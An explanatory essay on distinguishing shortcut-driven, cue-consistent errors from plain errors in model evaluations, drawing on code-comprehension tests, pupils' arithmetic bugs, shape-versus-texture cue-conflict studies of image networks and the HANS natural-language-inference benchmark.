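# Separating shortcut reliance from plain error in model evaluations

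## Why a wrong answer needs a second label

Researchers usually test an AI model on questions with known answers and report its accuracy, the percentage it gets right. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. Some are plain mistakes, such as a slip in arithmetic. Others occur because something in the question, perhaps a suggestive word or a familiar layout, led the model to a particular wrong answer. Some evaluations count these errors separately. Their designers plant a misleading hint, work out beforehand which wrong answer it leads to, and then count how many of the model's errors match that answer.

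A few lines of Python are enough to show the idea:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 1:
            total += n
    return total
```

The condition `n % 2 == 1` holds for odd numbers, so despite its name this function adds up the odd ones. Suppose a model has to predict the output for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], which is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A model that relies on the name will add 2 and 4 and answer 6. A model that follows the code but drops the 1 will answer 8. Accuracy counts the 6 and the 8 equally, as one error each.

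The function's name is a *cue*, a feature of the input or a learned expectation that points to an answer without the reasoning the testers want to measure. The answer it points to, here 6, is the *cue answer*. A wrong answer that matches the cue answer is a *cue-consistent error*, whatever caused it. The 8 is an *other error* because no cue under test predicts it. Such errors are the usual evidence of plain error.

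The same function is useless for this purpose on the list [1, 2, 1], where the odd numbers add up to 2 and the only even number is also 2. A model that answers 2 may have traced the code or only read the function's name. An item like this is *non-diagnostic*, because the cue and correct reasoning give the same answer.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose Model A and Model B each answer 100 questions like the one about [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], where the name and the code lead to different outputs.

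| | Correct | Cue-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 36 | 4 |
| Model B | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Both models score 60%, but nine in ten of Model A's errors are the number predicted from the name, compared with one in four of Model B's. Because many wrong numbers are possible, Model A is unlikely to have given the predicted one 36 times by chance. How unlikely depends on how many wrong answers are available, and published scores correct for this in different ways. Model A probably relies on the name much of the time, while Model B mostly makes calculation errors.

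The difference shows up if both models are tested on code with accurate names and otherwise behave as before. Model A's 36 cue-consistent errors would become correct answers, raising its score to 96. Model B would gain only 10 correct answers and score 70. Someone who compared the two on ordinary, well-named code would pick Model A, even though bad names mislead it more easily.

The remedies may differ too. A single fix can correct errors that share a cause, as *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) explains, whereas random errors have no single root cause to repair. Evaluators commonly reduce random errors by asking the model the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer, since a model rarely repeats the same random error. That should help Model B but could make Model A worse. If a model gives the cue answer to a question in 60% of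 its attempts, the cue answer will win an outright majority of seven independent attempts about 71% of the time.

Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, found a similar contrast when they asked open models to check worked solutions of linear equations. Some solutions took the textbook route, and others were equally valid but contained unusual steps, such as needlessly doubling both sides. In single attempts, GPT-OSS 20B wrongly rejected 1.7% of valid textbook solutions and Qwen3-14B rejected 6.1%, and a majority vote over seven attempts brought both rates to zero. On valid but unusual solutions, the rates were 76% and 84% in single attempts, and 81% and 82% after voting. The comparison is imperfect because the single attempts were deterministic and the voting runs used random sampling, but voting removed the scattered errors and left the consistent ones about as common as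 before.

Polling different models has the same problem if they share the mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The results show that the errors were systematic, but not why the models chose those options, because the test had no cue answer fixed in advance.

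A model can repeat an error without being misled by a cue. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that sets up the right equations and then makes the same arithmetic slip in several attempts. More attempts won't fix that, but having a program do the arithmetic may. For Model A, the obvious things to try are hiding the name or running the code. Outside help can also work on tempting answers. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), most decisions moved from the tempting wrong option to the correct one once ordinary code supplied a missing prediction.

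### Conflict, aligned and neutral items

The question about [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] is a *conflict item*, meaning the cue answer is wrong. Only conflict items let a tester sort errors by whether they follow the cue.

Changing the 1 in `n % 2 == 1` to a 0 makes the function add the even numbers after all. The name is now accurate, 6 is the correct output, and the question has become an *aligned item*, one on which the cue answer is right. Aligned items reveal how much a model gains when the cue can be trusted, and a large gap between aligned and conflict accuracy is a sign that the cue matters to it. A correct answer to a single aligned item reveals little, since the model could have got it from the name or from the code. (The list [1, 2, 1] produces an aligned item by accident: the name misdescribes the function and still predicts the right output.)

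A *neutral item* is the same question with the cue removed or replaced by something uninformative, for instance with the function renamed `f`. Suppose Model A scores 96 on the neutral versions of its 100 questions. Then it can trace this code, and the misleading name overrides the answer it would otherwise have worked out. If it instead scores 60, failing the same questions as before, then it can't trace the harder functions, and it falls back on the name when it can't work out the answer. Model A makes 36 cue-consistent errors on the original questions in both cases, but in the second case hiding the name would only turn them into other errors, because the model lacks the skill to follow the code.

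As *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) points out, a raw count of how often a model chooses the tempting option includes questions it may have got wrong anyway. To exclude these, *MisleadQA* (2026) counts such choices only on questions that the model answers correctly without the misleading text.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a case in which a model misjudged the range of values a function could return, apparently because the parameter names suggested an upper and a lower bound. The model erred about 57% of the time when the parameters were called "upper" and "lower", but only about 3% of the time when they were called "a" and "b". Without the version with neutral names, the 57% error rate would look like a sign that the code was hard.

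Studies of code tend to build such versions as matched sets. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 short Python snippets in three versions each: one in which the words and the code agree, one with a changed word (say "even" to "odd") and one with a changed piece of code (say 0 to 1). *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents programs with their original names, with placeholders such as func0 and var0, and with names borrowed from an unrelated program. These correspond roughly to aligned, neutral and conflict items. The paper also points out that a fall in performance does not by itself show how names affect a model, because the renamed code might just be unfamiliar to the model. A more telling check is whether the model's answers move toward what the misleading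 names suggest.

### What the design requires

Sorting errors this way depends on three conditions. The first is that the testers fix the cue answer before they run the model, because afterwards it is too easy to find an explanation for any output. The answer 8, for example, is the sum of 3 and 5, the odd primes in the list, so a reader could decide that the model had treated the function as summing odd primes. Abdelsalam and colleagues avoid this by comparing each output with behaviour they derived from the cue beforehand. They then label the output as consistent with the cue, with the actual execution of the code, with both or with neither.

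The cue answer must also differ from the correct answer, which rules out [1, 2, 1]. Each item needs to be checked for this, because a misleading name can still suggest the correct answer. The same problem arises when models write tests for code. A test that passes under both readings of a function cannot show which reading the model used. Abdelsalam and colleagues label such tests non-discriminating.

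The question must also allow wrong answers that the cue doesn't suggest. If it were "Does this function return 9, yes or no?", a model that followed the function's name and a model that got the addition wrong would both say no, so every error would be cue-consistent. Yes-or-no questions can still show that something is misleading a model, if it scores far below chance on conflict items, but they don't allow errors to be sorted into two categories.

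### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a rule that bases its answer on a cue and works only while that cue happens to match the correct answer. The term owes much to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped a range of known failures under the heading of shortcut learning. In its toy example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but drops to random guessing when the positions no longer match the shapes, because it learned to use only position.

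At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. If the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, all three rules give the same answers, so no amount of test data can separate them. In the vocabulary above, every item in such a test set is non-diagnostic. The designer has to break the link between position and shape on purpose.

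Something similar has happened outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among some hospitals' patients than others'.

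A shortcut can still be a sensible rule. Grass is decent evidence of cows, and programmers usually give their functions accurate names. Shen and colleagues stress that using names is expected and often beneficial, for people as well as for models. It becomes a problem when a function's name doesn't match its code and the model still relies on the name.

### Faulty rules in pupils' arithmetic

Education researchers were reading wrong answers this way decades before there were language models to test. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who consistently followed a wrong rule in arithmetic, though his teacher believed for a good part of the school year that his errors were random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other. In one word problem he had to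 add 2975 and 1828. His columns, from the right, gave 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3 and handed in 3191 instead of 4803. He had set the problem up correctly, but the teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

The researchers represented a skill as a network of small procedures and attached faulty versions to each, so that a computer could work out which wrong answers a given fault, or "bug", would produce. For 15300 − 9522, the correct answer is 5778, but a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column will write 14222. That number is in effect a cue answer, because it is a wrong result predicted in advance from a specific faulty rule. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented misconceptions into runnable programs, with the numbers in each problem chosen so that the misconception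 always applies. The paper uses these programs to test whether language models can predict pupils' mistakes. Across nine models, accuracy was 66% at solving the problems and 40% at inferring a pupil's faulty rule from one worked mistake and applying it to a differently framed problem.

Brown and colleagues also explained how such inferences go wrong. Several distinct bugs can produce the same wrong answer, and a pupil with a bug can still get a particular problem right. In a game they built, teachers diagnose a simulated pupil, and one team saw the pupil add 17 and 5 to get 13. The team decided that he was adding the carried digit to the units digit within a column (7 + 5 = 12, and 1 + 2 = 3). But he answered 15 on 21 + 39, where the team's rule gives 51, and 21 on 51 + 1707. Adding up every digit in the problem gives all three of his answers, and on 17 + 5 it gives the same answer as the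 team's rule.

For this reason, *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) attributed a bug to a pupil only if the bug reproduced the pupil's answers to an entire test, digit for digit. It set aside unsystematic errors as "slips", in which pupils did something they had not intended.

The same caution applies to Model A. A cue-consistent error is evidence that the model used a shortcut, but not proof. A single answer of 6 is weak evidence, since a model that added 1, 2 and 3 and then stopped would also get 6. Thirty-six cue-consistent errors over many different lists are much harder to explain by accident, but the model could still have followed a different rule. If it regularly misread `n % 2 == 1` as a test for even numbers, it would give the cue answer every time, whatever the function was called. The model's written explanation might not reveal the cause, because the explanation need not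 reflect what determined the answer. Renaming the function `f` would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model still answers 6, the name was probably not the cause.

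## Images with the shape of one object and the texture of another

In a picture of a cat with elephant skin, the shape indicates a cat and the texture indicates an elephant, so the label that software gives the picture shows which cue it relied on. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 such pictures to find out which cue convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely on more. CNNs pass small learned filters over an image in many successive layers, and in 2018 they were the standard tool for recognising objects.

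Earlier evidence was mixed on whether CNNs recognize objects by shape or by texture. On the usual account, a CNN combines edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and then combines the parts into a whole car. But CNNs could still label pictures after researchers had destroyed the overall shape, and they did badly on line sketches, which keep the shape but have no texture. One CNN could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which can show fur but not a whole cat. Its five best guesses still included the right label for 70% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

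### Making the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues removed texture from images, using black silhouettes and edge drawings, to see how far accuracy would fall. The CNNs did much worse than people on both. But the networks had been trained on photographs and never on silhouettes, so the images may have been too unfamiliar. (Renamed code raises the same difficulty.) The researchers wanted images that looked more like photographs and in which the shape and texture came from different objects.

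These images were made with style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. A trained network describes the first picture by which visual features appear where, and the second by which features tend to occur together, regardless of where. A program then adjusts a new image until it fits both descriptions. If the first picture is a cat and the second is a close-up of elephant skin, the result is a cat with elephant skin.

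Geirhos and colleagues made the images from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, car, clock and keyboard, and 48 textures, three per category. The texture was skin or fur for animals, and a photograph of many bottles side by side for bottles. They kept only pictures that all four CNNs in the study labelled correctly. Otherwise, a network that failed to answer "cat" might have been unable to recognise that cat in the original photograph.

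The set has 1,280 images, five for each pairing of 16 shapes with 16 textures. In 80 of them, the shape and texture belong to the same category, such as a bicycle with a texture made of bicycles. These are aligned items, and the researchers left them out when they calculated the preference for shape or texture. The other 1,200 are conflict items only by the convention that shape decides what an object is. The researchers told their human participants that there was no right or wrong answer, so "elephant" is an error for a cat with elephant texture only under that convention. Most people would accept it, since a cat in an elephant costume is still a cat. Texture is then the misleading cue, and the cue answer is the texture's category, which the researchers fixed when they made the image.

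### What people and networks answered

Ten people saw each picture for about a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figures for the CNNs were 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Ten other people still showed a substantial preference for shape when asked to ignore it and click on the texture.

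Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks relied on texture because of their training data. If texture is enough to label most ImageNet photographs, training does little to make a network learn anything else. To test this, they repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. They made this dataset, called Stylized-ImageNet, with a different style-transfer program from the one used for the test pictures, so that a network couldn't do well on the test merely because it had been trained on the same program's output.

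A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. The same network design can therefore rely mainly on either cue, depending on the images it is trained on. The CNN with the 9-pixel patches reached a top-five accuracy of only 10% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, which suggests that the repainting had removed most of the useful information in small patches. Training on the repainted images also made ResNet-50 more robust to most kinds of image distortion, though not to blurring. However, it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%.

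### What the ratio leaves out

All of these preferences come from one formula, usually called the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of conflict items on which the answer matches the shape's category, and N_texture is the number on which it matches the texture's. If a network labels the elephant-skinned cat "boat", the answer counts toward neither number. In the terms used for Models A and B, the formula counts cue-consistent errors and leaves out all others.

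Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give an example of two networks that this makes indistinguishable:

| | Matches shape | Matches texture | Matches neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 8% | 2% | 90% | 80% |
| Network 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Network 1 rarely recognises either of the two categories in the pictures, while Network 2 recognises one of them every time. The ratio is 80% for both, since 8/(8 + 2) = 80/(80 + 20).

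Changes in the ratio are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a network matches the shape on 40% of pictures and the texture on 40%, and after a change in its training matches them on 30% and 10%. Its shape bias has risen from 50% to 75%, even though it recognises fewer shapes. Random guessing also distorts the ratio. A program that picks one of the 16 categories at random will match the shape one time in sixteen and the texture equally often, which gives it a shape bias of 50%, closer to the human figure than any of the four original CNNs.

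Kim and colleagues stored the internal numbers of several ResNets with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2, which makes a network less accurate. Shape bias rose as accuracy fell. It may have risen because the networks were drifting from a strong texture preference towards guesswork.

The discarded answers can make up half or more of the total. Kim and colleagues found that when a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose from all their labels, 4% of their answers matched the shape, 21% matched the texture, and the other three quarters matched neither. When the choice was restricted to a preselected set of categories, as in the original test, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture, so half still matched neither.

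Restricting predictions to the permitted categories can make a network appear to recognise things it didn't. Kim and colleagues describe a network whose top three predictions are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". Rabbit isn't a permitted category, so the evaluation discards it and records "cat". If the picture has the shape of a cat, this counts as a shape decision, even though the network's top prediction was wrong. But the restriction can affect the ratio much less than the counts. ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 19% over all labels and 22% over the restricted set.

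None of this was hidden in the original study. Geirhos and colleagues plotted the share of answers that matched either cue beside their main chart, and acknowledged in a footnote that many of the pictures seemed hard to recognise for people and networks alike. But the ratio became the standard measure, and a reader who sees only the ratio can't tell how many answers it covers. (A later section compares it with other scores on the same data.)

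### Whether the contest was fair

A preference between two cues is informative only if both are visible. Kim and colleagues showed the cue-conflict pictures to 22 people and asked them to name both categories in each. The participants identified the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. They also agreed with each other more about shape (0.73) than about texture (0.29), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In some pictures the shape is harder to see than the texture, as in one with the shape of a bear and the texture of clocks, where no bear is visible.

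This complicates the comparison with people more than the comparison between networks. If people can identify the texture less than half the time even when asked for it, their 95.9% may partly reflect textures they couldn't make out. Geirhos and colleagues concluded from the control experiment that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape, but some participants may have clicked on the shape because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

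The shape and texture cues also overlap. Kim and colleagues compared how well CNNs and other networks did on each category across different kinds of picture. Accuracy on the style-transfer textures was correlated with accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings, though the two should have been unrelated if the cues were separate. Some of that correlation could arise because certain categories are easy in any form. The pictures are more direct evidence of overlap, since a "texture" of clocks contains round clock faces.

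Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add two objections. First, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A CNN adds up evidence from every position, so the texture contributes more. Second, the icons that people clicked on were small silhouettes, which might have biased them towards shape.

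There is good evidence for the first of these. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used versions of the cue-conflict pictures with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose across the 86 models they tested, and for ordinary networks it rose about as much as training on stylised images would have raised it. Geirhos and colleagues had also found that CNNs preferred texture less strongly in a control experiment where silhouettes were filled with texture and the background was left white. The objection about icons remains untested. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names, but their study had no conflict pictures, so it can't show how much difference the icons made.

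### Each cue in its own picture

Kim and colleagues responded with REFINED-BIAS, a new test that shows shape and texture in separate images. Ten of its 20 categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and the other ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberry and cheetah. To make the shape images, they cut out the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make the texture images, they rearranged patches taken from inside the object. There are 6,000 images, and people found them much easier than the originals, naming 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

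The scoring also changes. A network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet labels for each picture, and its score for that picture is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label, so ranking the correct label second gives a score of 1/2. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture pictures. A network that recognises neither cue gets two low numbers, whereas the old formula would have given it a respectable ratio.

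On this test, an ordinary ResNet-50 shows no preference, scoring 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. The 9-pixel network scores 0.05 and 0.72, as expected. The most useful results come from networks on which the two tests disagree. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny malicious changes to an image, raised one ResNet-50's shape bias on the old pictures from 22% to 74%. On this test, however, its shape sensitivity fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and its texture sensitivity also fell. Shape bias is a ratio, so it rose because the balance shifted toward shape, even though both abilities had weakened.

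A network can also become more sensitive to shape while its shape bias barely changes. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on ordinary and stylised photographs together, then fine-tuned it on ordinary ones. It was slightly more accurate than a standard ResNet-50 (76.7% against 76.1%), which they took as a sign that shape-based recognition helps. Kim and colleagues report that its shape bias is only 23%, almost the same as the standard network's, but its shape sensitivity is 0.68, well above the standard network's 0.56. If the stylised images did help by teaching the network about shape, the original shape-bias ratio did not reflect it.

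The case for REFINED-BIAS is partly circular, though. Kim and colleagues predicted how each kind of training would affect a network's preference, then treated results that matched their predictions as evidence for their test. The match also depends on the choice of categories. When they used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four kinds of training they expected to increase the preference for shape had a significant effect.

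REFINED-BIAS also contains no conflict items, because each picture has only one cue. It measures how well a network can use shape alone and texture alone. Kim and colleagues consider comparing the two a better-founded measure of preference. But a network might recognise both cues equally well in isolation and still follow one of them whenever they disagree, and detecting that requires pictures that contain both cues.

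### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues object to setting shape against texture at all. When the two cues conflict, a network may follow texture because it is more conspicuous, yet depend mostly on shape in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree. So they weakened one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy each network kept. In effect, they compared items that contain a cue with items that largely lack it. This design has no cue answer, and it can't show which wrong answers a feature causes.

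They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up smaller parts, which they call local shape. Twenty people did the same task. The figures below give accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs. CLIP is a network that learned to match images with their captions.

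| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 can usually still recognise a photograph after its texture is smoothed away, but usually not after its small parts are broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

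The two columns don't compare equal losses of information. On the researchers' own measures, a filter of nearly the same strength left about 52% of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. ResNet-50's accuracy fell more on the images that had lost more information, and one can't tell from these figures alone how accurate it would have been on a photograph that had lost 82% of its texture. Shuffling also creates edges that no real photograph has, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. People's accuracy also dropped on the shuffled pictures, though far less.

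Part of the disagreement is about the definitions of texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region with the same statistical properties throughout, which can contain small shapes at close range, as the wall of bottles does. The 6 by 6 grid in this experiment cuts the pictures into pieces about 37 pixels wide. Burgert and colleagues count a feature somewhat larger than that, such as an ear or a paw, as local shape. But if style transfer scattered several such features across a picture, they would belong to the texture under the first definition. So a network that relied on them could be classed as texture-biased in the 2018 test and shape-reliant in the 2025 one without the measurements contradicting each other.

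### The same pieces arranged as two animals

Doshi and colleagues tested for overall shape in a way that doesn't depend on how texture is defined. They used an image generator to produce sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, for example a wolf and an elephant. They made 72 pairs of pictures this way, using nine kinds of animal. A model scores a point only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly, which random guessing would achieve once in 81 tries on average.

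Any rule that uses only the pieces, not their arrangement, must give both pictures in a pair the same label, so it will get at least one wrong. The remaining way to solve a pair without processing the whole animal is to recognise new patterns that might appear where two pieces meet. CNNs restricted to small patches should be good at recognising such patterns, but they solved at most 5.5% of the pairs.

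An ordinary ResNet-50 solved 17% of the pairs. The best models came close to human performance, but ImageNet accuracy alone did not determine which models did best. Two vision transformers (a newer type of network that can relate distant parts of an image directly) of the same size and design had ImageNet accuracies of 76% and 75%. The first, trained on labelled photographs, solved 24% of the pairs. The second, SigLIP, was trained on images paired with text and solved 78%.

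Doshi and colleagues also tested networks trained in ways known to raise shape bias, including training on stylised images and adversarial training. These networks had much higher shape bias but were hardly any better at the anagrams. Stylised training did improve shape sensitivity in REFINED-BIAS, but a network can recognise many of the contour drawings in that test from a distinctive part, such as the neck of an hourglass. The anagrams require it to use the arrangement of the parts.

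A model may fail an anagram pair because it gives both pictures the same label, as it would if it relied only on the pieces. It may also fail because the pictures are in the style of paintings and it can't recognize either animal. The anagram score counts both cases the same way, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model uses a shortcut than a high score is that it doesn't.

The 2018 observation has held up. On pictures like these, ordinary ImageNet-trained CNNs tend to give the texture's category, and people tend to give the shape's. The finding that training data can change this has gained support. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on different kinds of images and found that it depended more on texture for satellite photographs and more on colour for medical ones. But the style-transfer pictures favour texture so much that we can't safely infer from them that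 CNNs rely on texture in ordinary photographs. The older CNNs are better described as depending on various kinds of local detail and making little use of how the parts fit together. This explains both the failures on anagrams and the fairly mild effect of the 3 by 3 shuffle, without having to classify a local feature such as an ear as shape or texture.

### Training on a child's view of the world

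A network can now score close to people on the original test. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) altered the training images to match how human vision develops. They combined decades of measurements of sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25. Because babies see poorly, the early training images were blurred and faded, without fine contrast, and they gradually became clearer.

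With this training regime, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million images rose from 34% to 90%, about the level of a four-year-old child, but the network lost some accuracy. A milder version had a shape bias of 70% and was slightly more accurate than the standard network (65.0% against 63.0%). Blur contributed less than earlier work had suggested. Simulating only the development of sharpness produced a shape bias of 41%, compared with 73% for contrast sensitivity alone. Presenting the same stages in random order produced a weaker preference for shape.

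Given the ratio's faults, 90% on its own would prove little, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a high score need not mean that a network processes shape. They therefore ran a second test, IllusionBench, which has 6,874 pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a city, whose elements are arranged to form a hidden outline, such as a guitar. They report separately how often a model names the hidden shape and how often it names the scene. The most shape-biased of their networks named the shape in 36% of pictures and the scene in 20%, and the separate figures also show that its answer matched neither in about 44%. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 9% of pictures, and a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, which does well on the original ratio, named it in only 14%.

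### Models that combine images and language

Several of these studies include models trained on both pictures and text, and the results depend heavily on the test. CLIP came closest to people in the experiments of Burgert and colleagues, and SigLIP was among the best at the anagrams. On the original cue-conflict pictures, Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in only one of three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, whereas REFINED-BIAS showed it in all three.

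The cue-conflict test can also be run on chatbots that accept images. For their comparison, Lu and colleagues took these models' scores from *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). Burgert and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that vision-language models use shape in a more human way than earlier networks did. Even so, the far smaller ResNet-50 with the childlike training had a higher shape bias than any of the vision-language models tested.

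Lu and colleagues also tested three chatbots, since replaced by newer models, on IllusionBench. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the hidden shape in 21% of pictures, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%. These figures probably understate how well the models could recognize the shapes. Lu and colleagues write that the models were explicitly told to look for the shape, but in the prompt they print, the models are told only to give the one ImageNet label that best fits the image, so a chatbot that named the scene had followed its instructions.

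## Sentence pairs that break a word-overlap rule

A network shown an image of a cat with elephant skin can answer "boat", and testers can count that answer separately from "elephant". One of the best-known tests for shortcuts in language accepts only two labels, so it doesn't allow a third answer like "boat". The test uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model reads a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. It should answer "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither.

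Many NLI models were trained on MNLI, a crowdsourced dataset with about 393,000 training pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) proposed that this training teaches models the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. The shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". The researchers built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models use such shortcuts.

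### Three nested rules

HANS targets three rules, which its designers call heuristics. Each one accepts a hypothesis because of its form:

| Heuristic | Accepts any hypothesis that is | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
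| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The rules are nested. A complete clause is also an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run contains only words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap rule will therefore get all three examples wrong, while a model that follows only the constituent rule may get only the last one wrong. To distinguish the rules, McCoy and colleagues made sure no pair written for a broader rule also fell under a narrower one.

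The MNLI training data favors these rules. When every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, the lexical overlap rule is right for 2,158 training pairs and wrong for 261, an accuracy of 89%. The exceptions are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by learning another shortcut, such as answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops a negation.

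A model's MNLI score barely depends on whether it gets the exceptions right. If they are as rare in MNLI's development set as in its training set, about seven of the 9,815 development pairs are exceptions, and getting all seven wrong would lower the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

HANS makes the exceptions common. Its 30,000 pairs come from 30 templates, ten for each heuristic. The heuristic gives the right answer on five of the ten (aligned items) and the wrong answer on the other five (conflict items). One subsequence template combines two nouns, a preposition and a verb to produce the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". The designers chose words that make every sentence plausible, so that a model can't succeed by rejecting absurd hypotheses such as "The book read the student". They also required each verb to appear in MNLI at least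 50 times in each grammatical pattern the template needed.

### Near-perfect on one half, near zero on the other

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN works from a diagram of each sentence's grammar. BERT, the strongest of the four, had also learned from a large body of ordinary text beforehand. All four are long outdated. Their accuracies were:

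| | MNLI | Aligned: lexical overlap | Aligned: subsequence | Aligned: constituent | Conflict: lexical overlap | Conflict: subsequence | Conflict: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50% on every HANS column. BERT's few successes on conflict items came mostly from particular templates. It correctly rejected entailment half the time when the hypothesis was the "unless" clause, as in "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran". It never did so when the hypothesis was the main clause, as in "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" and "The doctors resigned". It also scored 0% on swaps of subject and object,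 such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

### Why a single error proves little

The four models chose among MNLI's three labels, but HANS has only "entailment" and "non-entailment", so the researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". They merged the two because the choice between them is often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor didn't help the judge, but doesn't rule it out.

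The only possible wrong answer to a conflict item is "entailment", which is also the answer that word overlap suggests. The errors therefore can't be sorted by cause, as with a yes-or-no question about a program's output. A model that labels "The doctor near the actor danced" as entailing "The actor danced" may have only matched words, tried to work out the grammar but attached "danced" to the wrong noun, or guessed.

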